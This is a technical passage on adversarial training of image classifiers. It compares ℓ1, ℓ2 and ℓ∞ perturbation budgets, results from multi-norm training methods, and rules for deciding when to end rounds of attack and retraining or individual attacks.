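If none of an image's n values changes by more than ε, the whole change has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√n and an ℓ1 length of at most εn. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can reach 1.74 in ℓ2 and 96.4 in ℓ1. *S2O* (2026), an adversarial training method, uses the common ℓ2 budget of 128/255, or about 0.5, so an ℓ∞ attacker can make changes about 3.5 times as long as that budget allows. An ℓ2 attacker who puts the whole 0.5 into one value changes it by 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

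These conversions are worst cases, and swapping one threshold for the other changes the requirement. A model that withstands every ℓ2 change up to 1.74 also withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255, but a model that withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 changes only up to 0.031. The gap widens with image size. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) note that an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 to a 224 by 224 pixel image can have an ℓ2 length of about 3 and an ℓ1 length of about 1,100. Their budgets in those norms were 2 and 72.

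A classifier that is robust in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ also has some ℓ2 robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) calculated the guaranteed ℓ2 radius for an ℓ1 budget of 12 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For an arbitrary classifier, it is only 0.22. For a linear classifier it is 0.62, because if neither of two perturbations crosses a flat boundary, no weighted average of them does either. Deep networks are at best piecewise linear, so for them 0.62 is a rule of thumb. It held up fairly well when Croce and Hein trained networks with several pairs of budgets for which the linear calculation gives about 0.62, from 16/255 in ℓ∞ with 6 in ℓ1 to 4/255 with 24, and found that the networks had similar ℓ2 robustness curves.

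### Absolute and relative distances

Pixel scaling can cause larger errors than the choice of norm. With pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every distance is 255 times as large. Many networks also divide each colour value by its standard deviation. If that is 0.25, a distance measured after the division is four times too large. Maini and colleagues state all their budgets for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is a sensible convention for any stopping threshold.

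Dividing the perturbation's norm by the image's norm, as DeepFool's robustness score does, avoids the problem because multiplying all pixel values by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio also stays the same if the resolution is increased by replacing each pixel with a block of four identical ones, since this doubles the ℓ2 norms of both the image and the same visible change.

But brightness can change the ratio a lot. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 is 1.8% of the ℓ2 norm of a CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values around 0.5, and 9% for a dark one with values around 0.1. The ratio also doesn't give a target that works for every data set. The undefended networks that Yan and colleagues measured had average ℓ2 ratios from 0.205 on MNIST (LeNet) to 0.0016 on ImageNet (ResNet). Threat models usually set an absolute limit, so a stopping rule should normally use absolute distances too.

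### How far ℓ∞ training carries over

Most adversarial training uses ℓ∞ attacks. Three teams each trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, this way on CIFAR-10 and then attacked it in all three norms, with budgets of about 8/255, 0.5 and 12. The last column gives the share of images that the network classified correctly under every attack, often called union accuracy. It can't be higher than the lowest of the accuracies in the individual norms.

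| Tests by | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Patil and colleagues | 48.8% | 62.3% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Croce and Hein | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

Much of the robustness carries over to ℓ2, where direct training reached 68.7% in Croce and Hein's tests, but very little carries over to ℓ1. Their lower ℓ1 figure probably comes from a stronger attack, a newer ℓ1 version of AutoPGD.

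Robustness from ℓ∞ training transfers to ℓ2 less reliably on ImageNet. In Croce and Hein's tests, an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 29.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but 17.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 2 and 0.0% at an ℓ1 budget of 255. DeiT-S, a transformer, scored 35.6%, 40.1% and 3.1% on the same three tests.

On MNIST, a gradient attack can miss the weakness. Tramèr and Boneh found that their ℓ∞-trained network did well against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but its accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2 fell to 11.3% when they added gradient-free attacks. The network's first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so a small change to one has no effect and its gradient is zero. The gradient therefore doesn't reveal that a large change would pass the threshold.

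### What training on several norms costs

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train against attacks in several norms. Their "max" strategy attacks each image once per norm and trains on the result with the highest loss, while "avg" trains on all the results. With three norms, both take about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training. Multi steepest descent (MSD), by Maini and colleagues, runs a single attack that tries a step in each norm at every iteration and keeps the step that gives the highest loss.

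Other methods save time by attacking in only one norm per batch. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks the norm at random from the three. Croce and Hein's E-AT leaves out ℓ2, relying on the 0.62 estimate, and chooses between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, more often picking the norm in which the model currently makes more errors.

Croce and Hein compared the methods on ResNet-18. The accuracies below come from full training runs, and the times from short fine-tuning runs on the same type of network:

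| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

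E-AT comes within two points of the best result against all three norms and takes about a third as long as max. Every method loses some ℓ∞ robustness, and most lose clean accuracy too.

Reducing the number of attack steps is a poor way to save training time. Patil and colleagues trained with MSD for 1,693 minutes at 50 steps per attack and got 47.0% accuracy against all three norms. With ten steps, training took 342 minutes and accuracy fell to 33.3%. With five steps, training took 185 minutes and accuracy was only 12.6%, lower than the 15.7% from plain ℓ∞ training in about the same time.

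Newer methods have improved these figures slowly. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) adds a loss term that pulls together the model's predictions on adversarial examples from two norms. On ResNet-18 it reached 44.6% against all three norms, compared with 44.0% for max, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. On a much larger network it reached 53.3%, compared with 51.6% for E-AT. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still describes the gains from multi-threat training and several related approaches as limited.

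Training on several norms also makes training accuracy less useful for deciding when to stop. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 models trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations reached 100% training accuracy, but the better one classified only 61.1% of test images correctly under both attacks. Separate models for the two norms scored 71.0% and 66.2%, each against the attack it was trained on.

A few epochs of training can make a network more robust in one norm and less robust in another, so measuring only one norm can miss either the gain or the loss. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a strong ℓ∞-trained network with E-AT for three epochs. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

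The norm in which a model is least robust depends on the budgets. For E-AT on ResNet-18, it is ℓ∞ at the usual budgets. When Jiang and Singh reduced the ℓ∞ budget to 2/255 and retrained, robust accuracy was lowest in ℓ1, at 55.4%. When they instead raised the ℓ2 budget to 1.5, it was lowest in ℓ2, at 25.5%. That budget is far above 0.62, the limit up to which E-AT can safely leave ℓ2 attacks out of training. RAMP, which trained on ℓ2 attacks, reached 37.2% in ℓ2.

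### Do small norms match what people notice?

Researchers often use p-norms (the family that includes ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) to approximate which changes people wouldn't notice. This works well for very small ℓ∞ changes, as the panda picture showed. The norms also take little compute, and anyone can check whether an attack stayed within the allowed size.

But a change can be hard to notice and still have a large norm. Moving a white square, 16 pixels wide, one pixel to the right on a black CIFAR-sized image changes 32 pixels, or 96 colour values, from one extreme to the other. The change measures 1 in ℓ∞, 9.8 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1, far beyond all the usual budgets, though a person would see the same square. A noticeable change can also have a small norm, since an ℓ1 budget of 12 permits four white pixels on a black background. The norms also ignore where the changes are, so four altered pixels count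 the same in the middle of a face as among leaves.

Robustness in a norm may give no protection against changes that people consider harmless. Tramèr and Boneh tested an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network that was 71.0% accurate against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. When the attacker could also choose to rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, accuracy against the worse of the two attacks was 8.7%. Training on both attacks raised that accuracy to 65.7%, but accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a weaker version of each. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) tests rotation, scaling, brightness and patches separately from the three norms.

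An alternative is to train against a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two images, but this isn't clearly better. On eight kinds of attack outside the three norms, Croce and Hein measured an average accuracy of 33.9% for a network trained this way and 40.4% for one trained with E-AT, although the two had different architectures. The perceptually trained network did much better on artificial fog (53.5% compared with 34.8%). For a stopping rule, a p-norm is a reasonable limit on how much an attacker may change pixel values, but it is a poor general measure of how visible the changes are.

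### A procedure for choosing

1. Start with the threat model. If the attacker can alter a few pixels strongly, use ℓ1. If the attacker can alter the whole image faintly, use ℓ∞. Use ℓ2 if the limit is on total energy. If the attacker can choose among them, include every norm in the rule.
2. Fix the units. Measure absolute distances on pixel values from 0 to 1, and record the image size with the threshold.
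3. Base the stopping rule on the chosen norm, for example on a low quantile of the distances.
4. Measure the other norms at the same checkpoints, on a smaller set of images if necessary. Include at least one attack that doesn't use gradients.

When the rule covers several norms, their distances are in different units and can't simply be averaged. Dividing each by its own budget makes them comparable:

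```
s(x) = min over p of  d_p(x) / ε_p
```

An image's distance in a given norm is the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model, and s(x) is the smallest ratio of distance to attack budget across the norms. The model withstands every allowed attack on x exactly when s(x) is above 1. Suppose an image has distances of 0.04 in ℓ∞, 0.45 in ℓ2 and 20 in ℓ1. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the ratios are 1.28, 0.90 and 1.67, so s(x) is 0.90 and an allowed ℓ2 attack can fool the model. A stopping rule can use a quantile of s(x) in the same way as a quantile of the distance in a single norm.

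If robustness collapses in a monitored norm while improving in the chosen norm, the team should check whether a real attacker could exploit the weakness. If so, the team should include the monitored norm in both the training and the stopping rule. If not, the run can continue, and the team should report the weakness with the final result.

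## Deciding when to end rounds of attack and retraining

Measuring distances in a suitable norm shows how robust a model is after each round of attack and retraining. A team still needs a rule for ending the rounds, and the possible rules look at different signals:

| Rule | The rounds end when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | The attack finds no example that the training set lacks | A weak attack runs out of examples early |
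| Distance threshold | The smallest successful perturbations reach a target size | The attack may overestimate the distance |
| Plateau | The distance stops growing by a set amount | Random error can hide a gain or look like one |
| Stable weights | Retraining hardly changes the weights | The weights may swing back and forth forever |
| Stable attack | New adversarial examples resemble the previous ones | They may still fool the model |
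| Attack cost | An attack needs more than a set number of steps or hours | A better attack may be far cheaper |
| Cap | The number of rounds reaches a limit | The limit is unrelated to robustness |

### RAD: stop when the attack finds nothing new

In RAD, the round-based algorithm for spam filters, Li and colleagues model the sender of a malicious message as an attack O(β, xᵢ). The attack takes the filter's weights β and an original message xᵢ and returns a rewritten version. Each malicious message has its own growing set of rewritten versions, Nᵢ:

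```
RAD
N_i ← empty set, for every malicious message i
repeat:
    β ← train(original data + all N_i)
    new ← empty set
    for every malicious message i:
        x' ← O(β, x_i)
        if x' is not in N_i:  add x' to new
        add x' to N_i
until new is empty
return β
```

Every attack starts from the original message, so the changes don't pile up from round to round.

In the main version of the attack, the sender tries to minimize f(x) + c(x, xᵢ), where f is the filter's score, which is positive for spam, and c(x, xᵢ) is the cost of changing the original message xᵢ into x. The attack picks a feature at random, such as the frequency of a word, changes it to lower this sum, and repeats until progress stalls. If the filter still catches the result, the attack returns the original message.

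RAD can therefore run out of new examples because the attack returns only versions that are already in the training set, or because it finds no version that gets past the filter. As written, the algorithm counts an unchanged original as new the first time, because Nᵢ starts empty, which can add a round.

In the experiments, when this rule ended the loop, it did so after 5 to 20 rounds. RAD did nearly as well as SMA on Enron emails reduced to 30 yes-or-no features. SMA is an earlier method that minimizes the loss under attack directly but can't handle many more than 30 features, whereas RAD also worked with 2,000. On unaltered MNIST digits, RAD never did significantly worse than ordinary training. Li and colleagues made it faster by grouping similar malicious messages and attacking only the centre of each group, but "nothing new" then applies only to those centres.

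### Why the final loss is an upper bound

The adversarial risk is the loss after every malicious sender has responded to the filter. Let l(x) be the filter's loss on x, which is never negative. The adversarial risk L_A and RAD's final training loss L_N are:

```
L_A(β) = Σ_harmless l(x_i) + Σ_malicious l(O(β, x_i))             + α‖β‖_p^p
L_N(β) = Σ_harmless l(x_i) + Σ_malicious Σ_(x in N_i or x = x_i) l(x) + α‖β‖_p^p
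```

The last term in each penalizes large weights. Li and colleagues prove that L_N(β), for any β, is at least as large as the lowest adversarial risk that any filter of this type can achieve:

1. Let β* be the weights with the lowest training loss, and assume that the last training step found them. Then L_N(β) ≥ L_N(β*) for every β.
2. The last round added nothing new, so the attack's response to β* is already in Nᵢ for every malicious message. L_N(β*) therefore includes the loss on that response.
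3. Remove all the other losses on malicious messages from L_N(β*). Losses are never negative, so the total can't rise. What remains is L_A(β*).
4. L_A(β*) can't be lower than the minimum of L_A over all weights.

Steps 2 and 3 also apply to whatever weights the last training step produced, so the finished filter's adversarial risk is no higher than its training loss. This is true even if training didn't find the best weights, as it usually doesn't with neural networks.

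Suppose there is one malicious message with two rewritten versions, a and b. The harmless messages have a total loss of 0.5, and the losses on the original, a and b are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, so the training loss is 1.1, leaving out the penalty on the weights. If the attack on the finished filter returns a, the adversarial risk is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The difference of 0.2 comes from the original and b, which the sender wouldn't use. Each further round can add more unused versions, so the training loss can become a looser upper bound on the adversarial risk.

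### When the bound fails

The bound covers only the attack that RAD used. Suppose, in the invented example, that a real spammer finds a version c that the attack missed and that has a loss of 1.5. The adversarial risk is then 2.0, but RAD would still have stopped with a training loss of 1.1.

Li and colleagues partly allow for this by running the attack from several random starting points. Let p_L be the probability that an attack with L starts misses the best rewrite, and let B be the number of malicious messages. With probability at least 1 − p, the bound on the number of mistakes holds after adding:

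```
δ(p) = B·p_L + ( √( ln²p − 8·B·p_L·ln p ) − ln p ) / 2
```

For 1,000 malicious messages with p_L at 1% and p at 5%, δ is about 19 messages. In the experiments, p_L fell quickly as the number of starts grew. But "best" means best under the assumed cost function, so the guarantee doesn't cover a sender who can easily make changes to which the function assigns a high cost.

Discarding or reweighting old examples also removes the guarantee. If the team in the example deletes version a to save memory, the same filter has a training loss of 0.7, which is below its adversarial risk of 0.9. The loss is also 0.7 if the team keeps the original balance between spam and harmless mail by averaging the losses on the original message and versions a and b, so that the three count as one message. Li and colleagues also allow the loop to stop after a set number of rounds or when the weights change little,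 but the proof assumes that it stopped for neither reason.

For image classifiers, finding "nothing new" usually has to mean that the attack no longer succeeds. The attack's success on the training images is a poor measure, because a network can resist every attack on them and still fail on more than half of the attacked test images, as the wide network of Mądry and colleagues did. Counting successes on held-out images avoids this problem, but the count may never reach zero.

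### Whether the loop has to end

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied a similar loop for models that must meet a formal requirement. A search finds the input that violates the requirement most, training finds weights that correct every violation found so far, and the two steps repeat. They proved that the loop ends for linear models whose inputs lie in a bounded region with flat sides, because the worst violation is always at one of the region's finitely many corners. They also proved that it ends for some single neurons and showed that it can run forever when inputs are unbounded. They left open whether it always ends for neural networks with bounded inputs, such as image classifiers.

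The loop can also run forever if the search returns any violation rather than the worst one. In the paper's example, a model has a single weight θ and outputs θ − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. This requires θ to be at least 1, and training picks the smallest θ that meets the requirement on the examples found so far. The worst violation is at x = 1, so one correction is enough if the search returns it. If the search instead returns 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, θ rises through the same values and never passes 1/2.

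A plateau rule would end this loop with a bad model. The gain first falls below 0.01 at the ninth example, when θ is 0.41 and the model is still wrong for 59% of the inputs. The plateau comes from the weak search, since the right value of θ was available from the start.

In Boetius and colleagues' experiments, searches that stopped at the first violation did not cause this problem and often made the process faster. They also repaired MNIST classifiers by searching first with BIM (the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD). Once BIM found nothing more, they switched to a verifier, a program guaranteed to find a violation if one exists. BIM was about ten times as fast as the verifier, but the verifier often found violations that BIM had missed, and the repair then needed several more rounds. It therefore makes sense to start a stronger search once an attack finds nothing new.

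For most large models no complete verifier is practical, so the evidence of robustness is a long run of failed attacks. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains language models in rounds, one model received no further training after all 227,944 attack attempts on the training behaviours had failed. If the attempts were independent, the attack success rate would be below about 1 in 76,000 with 95% confidence. But repeated attempts at the same behaviours with the same attacks aren't independent, and the count doesn't cover other attacks. The paper measures its reported success rates on a separate set of behaviours.

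### Small changes in the weights or the attack

A rule based on small changes in the weights may never end the rounds, even for a linear classifier. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analysed a loop that trains only on the newest adversarial examples. Suppose a feature averages +0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.5:

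1. The model gives the feature a positive weight.
2. The attack shifts the first class down by 0.5, so its average becomes −0.3. The other class moves to +0.3.
3. Retraining on these examples makes the weight negative.
4. The attack now shifts the first class up by 0.5, to +0.7, and the next retraining makes the weight positive again.

They proved that the squared change in the weights each round is at least the sum of the squared weights on all features of this kind. With enough such features, the weights never settle. A stable solution exists in which these weights are zero, but alternating attack and retraining may not reach it. RAD would escape the cycle because it keeps old examples. Against a linear classifier, this attack can return only finitely many versions of each input, so it eventually produces nothing new.

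Small weight changes can also be misleading, since a low learning rate produces them whether or not the model is robust. If each round retrains a neural network from a new random start, the weights will differ greatly even when the training data have hardly changed.

Comparing successive sets of adversarial examples avoids these problems with the weights. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, derived a bound that depends on how much the attack's output shifts. Let Pₜ be the distribution of worst-case adversarial examples against model t, so that model t trains on Pₜ₋₁. The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the smallest average distance that examples from one must move to turn it into the other. If moving an example by some distance changes the loss by at most K times that distance, the bound is:

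```
robust risk of model T  ≤  (1/T) Σ_t r_t · loss(model t on P_(t−1))
                         + (1/T) Σ_t R_t · K · W(P_t, P_(t−1))
```

The robust risk is the average loss under the worst allowed attack. The weights rₜ can be any non-negative numbers that add up to T, and Rₜ is the sum of the first t of them. The published proof adds two exponents where it should multiply them. The formula above corrects this error for this simple type of loss. *Ignition Phase* (2025) has an earlier bound with a similar term for the accumulated shifts.

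Putting all the weight on the last round makes the meaning clearer:

```
robust risk of model T  ≤  loss(model T on P_(T−1))  +  K · W(P_T, P_(T−1))
```

The first term is the loss on the examples the model has just trained on. The second grows with the distance between those examples and the ones a new attack would produce. In the cycle Balcan and colleagues describe, the first term can be small in every round while the second stays large, because the attack keeps moving the same features by 0.5 in alternating directions.

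A team can estimate the shift by attacking each image once against model T − 1 and once against model T, then averaging the distance between the two results. This average is an upper limit on W for those images. Attacking the same model twice shows how much of the distance comes from random starting points.

Direct measurement is a better basis for stopping than the bound, because by this point the team has attacked model T and can measure its loss under attack. K is also hard to determine for a deep network and may be very large. The bound still helps explain why stable attacks matter.

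### A distance threshold in practice

In *Secure machine learning against adversarial samples at test time*, Lin, Njilla and Xiong (2022) add images with random noise and images from attacks to the training data, then retrain the network. They repeat this until the network reaches "acceptable robustness", a threshold on ℓ2 distance, or until they reach a maximum number of rounds. The finished system also uses noise when it makes predictions.

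Retraining has its own stopping point within each round. Lin and colleagues found that the validation loss hardly fell after the third epoch, while the training loss kept falling, so they recommend ending a retraining run after three epochs. Stopping then limits overfitting to the current set of images, but it doesn't show whether another round of attacks would help.

Lin and colleagues save time by generating attack images against the latest saved model while retraining continues, so some images target an older model than the one being trained. These images are still useful as training data, but checking a distance threshold requires a new attack on the model the team intends to keep.

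Lin and colleagues report that this training makes networks more robust to FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. Comparing the results of different attacks can reveal a faulty test. With equal budgets, an iterative attack such as BIM should normally do at least as much damage as one-step FGSM. If FGSM does more, the first thing to check is whether it had a larger ε or BIM's steps were too small to use its whole budget. Ten steps of 0.001, for example, can't change any pixel value by more than 0.01. If neither explains the result, the likely cause is gradient masking, where small steps follow misleading gradients that one large step jumps past.

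Running an iterative attack for longer is a useful next check. In *MemLoss* (2025), raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.10%, so the 40-step attack had already found nearly all the adversarial examples this method could find. This result alone doesn't rule out gradient masking, because all 1,000 steps rely on the model's gradients. *MemLoss* also tests with AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square attack.

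DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner have no fixed budget, so their results need a different check. High accuracy under DeepFool could mean that the attack failed, that a limit on its steps or perturbation size ended it early, or that the images were made by attacking another model. Since the loop stops on an ℓ2 distance, the distribution of distances for these two attacks is more informative than accuracy.

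Lin and colleagues did not test their defence against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around their noise and retraining. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Robustness to standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that the loop stopped at a good point.

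This rule requires replacing "acceptable" with a number, such as a 25% quantile above 0.5 in ℓ2. The attack should also have the same settings, including the number of steps, in every round. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that uneven computing budgets and unverified attack code can create a false sense of security. If the attack in round 5 has half as many steps as in round 4, the measured distance may rise even though the model is no better.

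### Attack cost and caps on rounds

Some teams may care more about how many steps an attack takes than about the size of the perturbation. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) measures both quantities before and after retraining, using an attack called RLAB. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, RLAB needed more steps and larger ℓ2 changes to fool the retrained models. A team could end the rounds once the average number of steps exceeds a target.

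The choice of attack matters a lot for such a rule. In the same paper, models retrained on examples from two other attacks, SimBA and Square, had error rates of 88.6% and 97.8%, respectively, when attacked with RLAB. A model retrained on RLAB's examples did better against the other two, with error rates of 7.8% under SimBA and 51.6% under Square.

New methods can also greatly reduce the computation an attack needs. A team that used the Carlini–Wagner attack to measure an attacker's work on MNIST would have overestimated it by a factor of about 540, because DDN finds adversarial examples at nearly the same distances with far fewer gradient computations. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) found that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, which gives them a computational advantage over defenders. He proposes using a model's predicted survival time under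 attack to reject weak designs early, which is a safer use of such estimates than declaring a model finished.

A cap on rounds is easy to apply and guarantees that training ends. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a language model trains repeatedly on phrases that make it fail on many inputs. The run ended after 100 rounds, or about two hours, while accuracy under attack was still trending upwards. The best version was over 83% accurate on the original validation data and over 48% accurate under attack. More rounds might have raised accuracy under attack, so a team should report whether a cap ended its run.

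### A six-round example

The following numbers are invented. A team trains on examples from one attack and measures the mean ℓ2 distance after each round with both that attack and a validation attack, which it never uses for training:

| Round | Training attack | Gain | Validation attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | – | 0.10 | – |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
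| 4 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 0.555 | 0.005 | 0.31 | −0.03 |

Suppose the team stops after a gain below 0.01 and keeps the model with the largest mean distance. If it measures distance with the training attack, it stops at round 6 and keeps that model, but if it uses the validation attack, it stops at round 5 and keeps the model from round 4. The round-6 model's mean distance under the validation attack is 0.31, about 11% below the round-4 model's. Its true mean distance can't be higher than 0.31, whatever the result with the training attack.

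A distance threshold has the same problem. Stopping when the training attack's distance reaches 0.5 would end the rounds at round 4, although the validation attack's distance never reaches 0.5. Stopping at 0.3 would end them at round 2, when the validation attack's distance is only 0.25.

The drop from 0.35 to 0.34 may be sampling error. Suppose the team measures 500 images and the distances have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of each mean is then 0.2/√500, or about 0.009. If the team draws new images every round, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 0.013, which is larger than the drop.

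Using the same images every round reduces the error in the measured change, because fixed differences between images cancel out. If the change per image has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the mean change over 500 images is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045. The drop is then a little more than twice the standard error. With 2,000 images, it would be more than four times the standard error. The attack's random starting points add more error, which the team can estimate by running the attack twice on the same model.

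Patience, the number of rounds without sufficient improvement that the team accepts before stopping, also protects against a single unlucky measurement. With a patience of 2, the example runs only one round longer, until round 6, and still keeps the model from round 4.

The rule should compare each distance with the last one that counted as an improvement. If the distances were 0.350, 0.358 and 0.366, each gain over the previous round would be only 0.008. But the third distance is 0.016 above 0.350, so slow but steady progress still counts.

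A floor on clean accuracy keeps the team from choosing a robust model that makes too many mistakes on unaltered images. Suppose clean accuracy over the six rounds is 94%, 92%, 90%, 87%, 85% and 84%. The team can keep the model from round 4 if the floor is 85%, but a floor of 88% forces it back to round 3, which gives up 0.02 of distance for three points of clean accuracy. The team should set the floor before training so that it isn't tempted to lower it after seeing a good distance.

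These parts fit together as follows:

```
best ← none,  reference ← 0,  waited ← 0
for round = 1 to maximum:
    attack the current model with the training attack, then retrain
    d ← mean distance under the validation attack, on the same held-out images
    a ← clean accuracy on held-out images
    if a ≥ floor and d ≥ reference + 0.01:
        best ← this model,  reference ← d,  waited ← 0
    otherwise:
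        waited ← waited + 1
    if waited = patience:  stop
return best
```

With a floor of 85%, this procedure returns the model from round 4 whether patience is 1 or 2. If no model meets the floor, it returns nothing, which is better than returning the last model without warning. The final robustness figure should still be measured on new images with a separate test attack.

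## Setting how hard the attack works and how fast it gets stronger

Within each round or epoch, a team also has to decide when to stop the attack on each image. This choice affects how much compute training takes, which examples the model learns from and the validation curve the team uses to decide when to end training.

### A fixed number of steps

Usually, every image gets the same number of PGD steps. The number needed depends on the step size. From a random starting point, a pixel value may have to move by up to 2ε to reach the opposite limit of the budget, which takes 12 steps of ε/6. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks with 10 to 40 steps of this size, and robustness hardly varied across that range.

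A fixed number of attack steps doesn't account for differences between images. In a ten-step attack, some images fool the model after one step, and the other nine steps only raise the loss further. Others still don't fool it after ten steps but might have after fifty.

### Stopping once the model is wrong

Friendly adversarial training (FAT), proposed by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, ends the attack soon after the model first misclassifies the image. If that happens at step s, the attack runs for:

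```
steps = min( s + τ, K )
```

The attack runs for at most K steps and stops early if the image fools the model, after a small number of extra steps, τ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives this rule with τ = 2. If K is 10, an image that first fools the model at step 3 then gets five steps, and one that never fools it gets all ten.

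A full attack can push an image far across the decision boundary, among the clean images of another class. The model then has to give different labels to inputs it can barely tell apart. Stopping the attack early is meant to prevent this. In a small network trained on two classes, 20-step PGD heavily mixed the classes' seventh-layer outputs, while an attack that stopped at the first error did not. Stopping at the first error also makes the attack longer as training goes on, because a more robust model takes more steps to fool.

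FAT saves time and raises clean accuracy, but two later comparisons found that it lowers robustness. In *Amata*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2020) compared it with ten-step PGD on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network. FAT took 37% less training time and raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 89.3%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 47.3% to 41.3%. They suspect that examples so close to the boundary have too little loss for effective training. In *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a smaller drop in robust accuracy, 3.5 points relative to seven-step training. FAT worked better with TRADES, a method that penalizes differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images, halving the training time while reducing robust accuracy by less than one point.

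Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), from Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, aims for the boundary itself. It starts with a PGD run at some initial budget. If the result fools the model, a bisection search looks along the line back to the original image for the shortest perturbation that still works. If it doesn't, the search continues outwards along the same line. Each image therefore gets its own ε, equal to its estimated distance d(x) from the boundary. The aim is to minimize:

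```
Σ_correct max( 0, d_max − d(x) )  +  β · Σ_wrong L(x, y)
```

The threshold d_max is a stopping rule for single images. An image adds nothing to the loss while it is at least that far from the boundary. Images that the model gets wrong stay unaltered, and β sets their weight.

Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at the shortest successful perturbation, with a suitable step size, increases the distance d(x). In practice, the search follows only one direction per image, so it can overestimate d(x). On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their MMA models matched the best models they had trained with carefully chosen fixed budgets. In *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) place instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), a 2019 method, in the same group of misclassification-based rules.

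### Stopping at a target loss

Yu and colleagues' own method ends the attack once the loss reaches a target ρ. The attack doesn't change an image whose loss is already that high. For any other image, it starts with a budget of 2/255, takes up to three PGD steps and checks the loss after each. If the loss is still below ρ after three steps, the budget grows by another 2/255, up to a maximum.

A cross-entropy loss of 1.5 means the model gives the correct label a probability of e^(−1.5), or 22%. Training on CIFAR-10 failed to converge when ρ was above 2.2. This value is close to 2.3, the loss of a model that gives all ten classes equal probability.

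These results are for a ResNet-18, always tested at 8/255. "Best" is the best checkpoint of the run and "last" the final one:

| Training | Clean, best | PGD-20, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8/255 | 82.0% | 52.6% | 48.2% | 42.9% |
| ρ = 1.5, at most 8/255 | 83.0% | 52.9% | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| ρ = 1.7, at most 14/255 | 76.4% | 56.3% | 48.9% | 47.2% |

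With the maximum at 8/255, the target loss mainly weakens the attack on easy images. AutoAttack accuracy fell by 2.7 points, and validation with PGD would not have shown the harm. Raising the maximum to 14/255 brought a small gain at the best checkpoint and a much flatter validation curve afterwards, but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. Some of that improvement may come from the larger budget alone. An image can also need up to 21 attack steps, since the budget grows in seven stages of three steps each.

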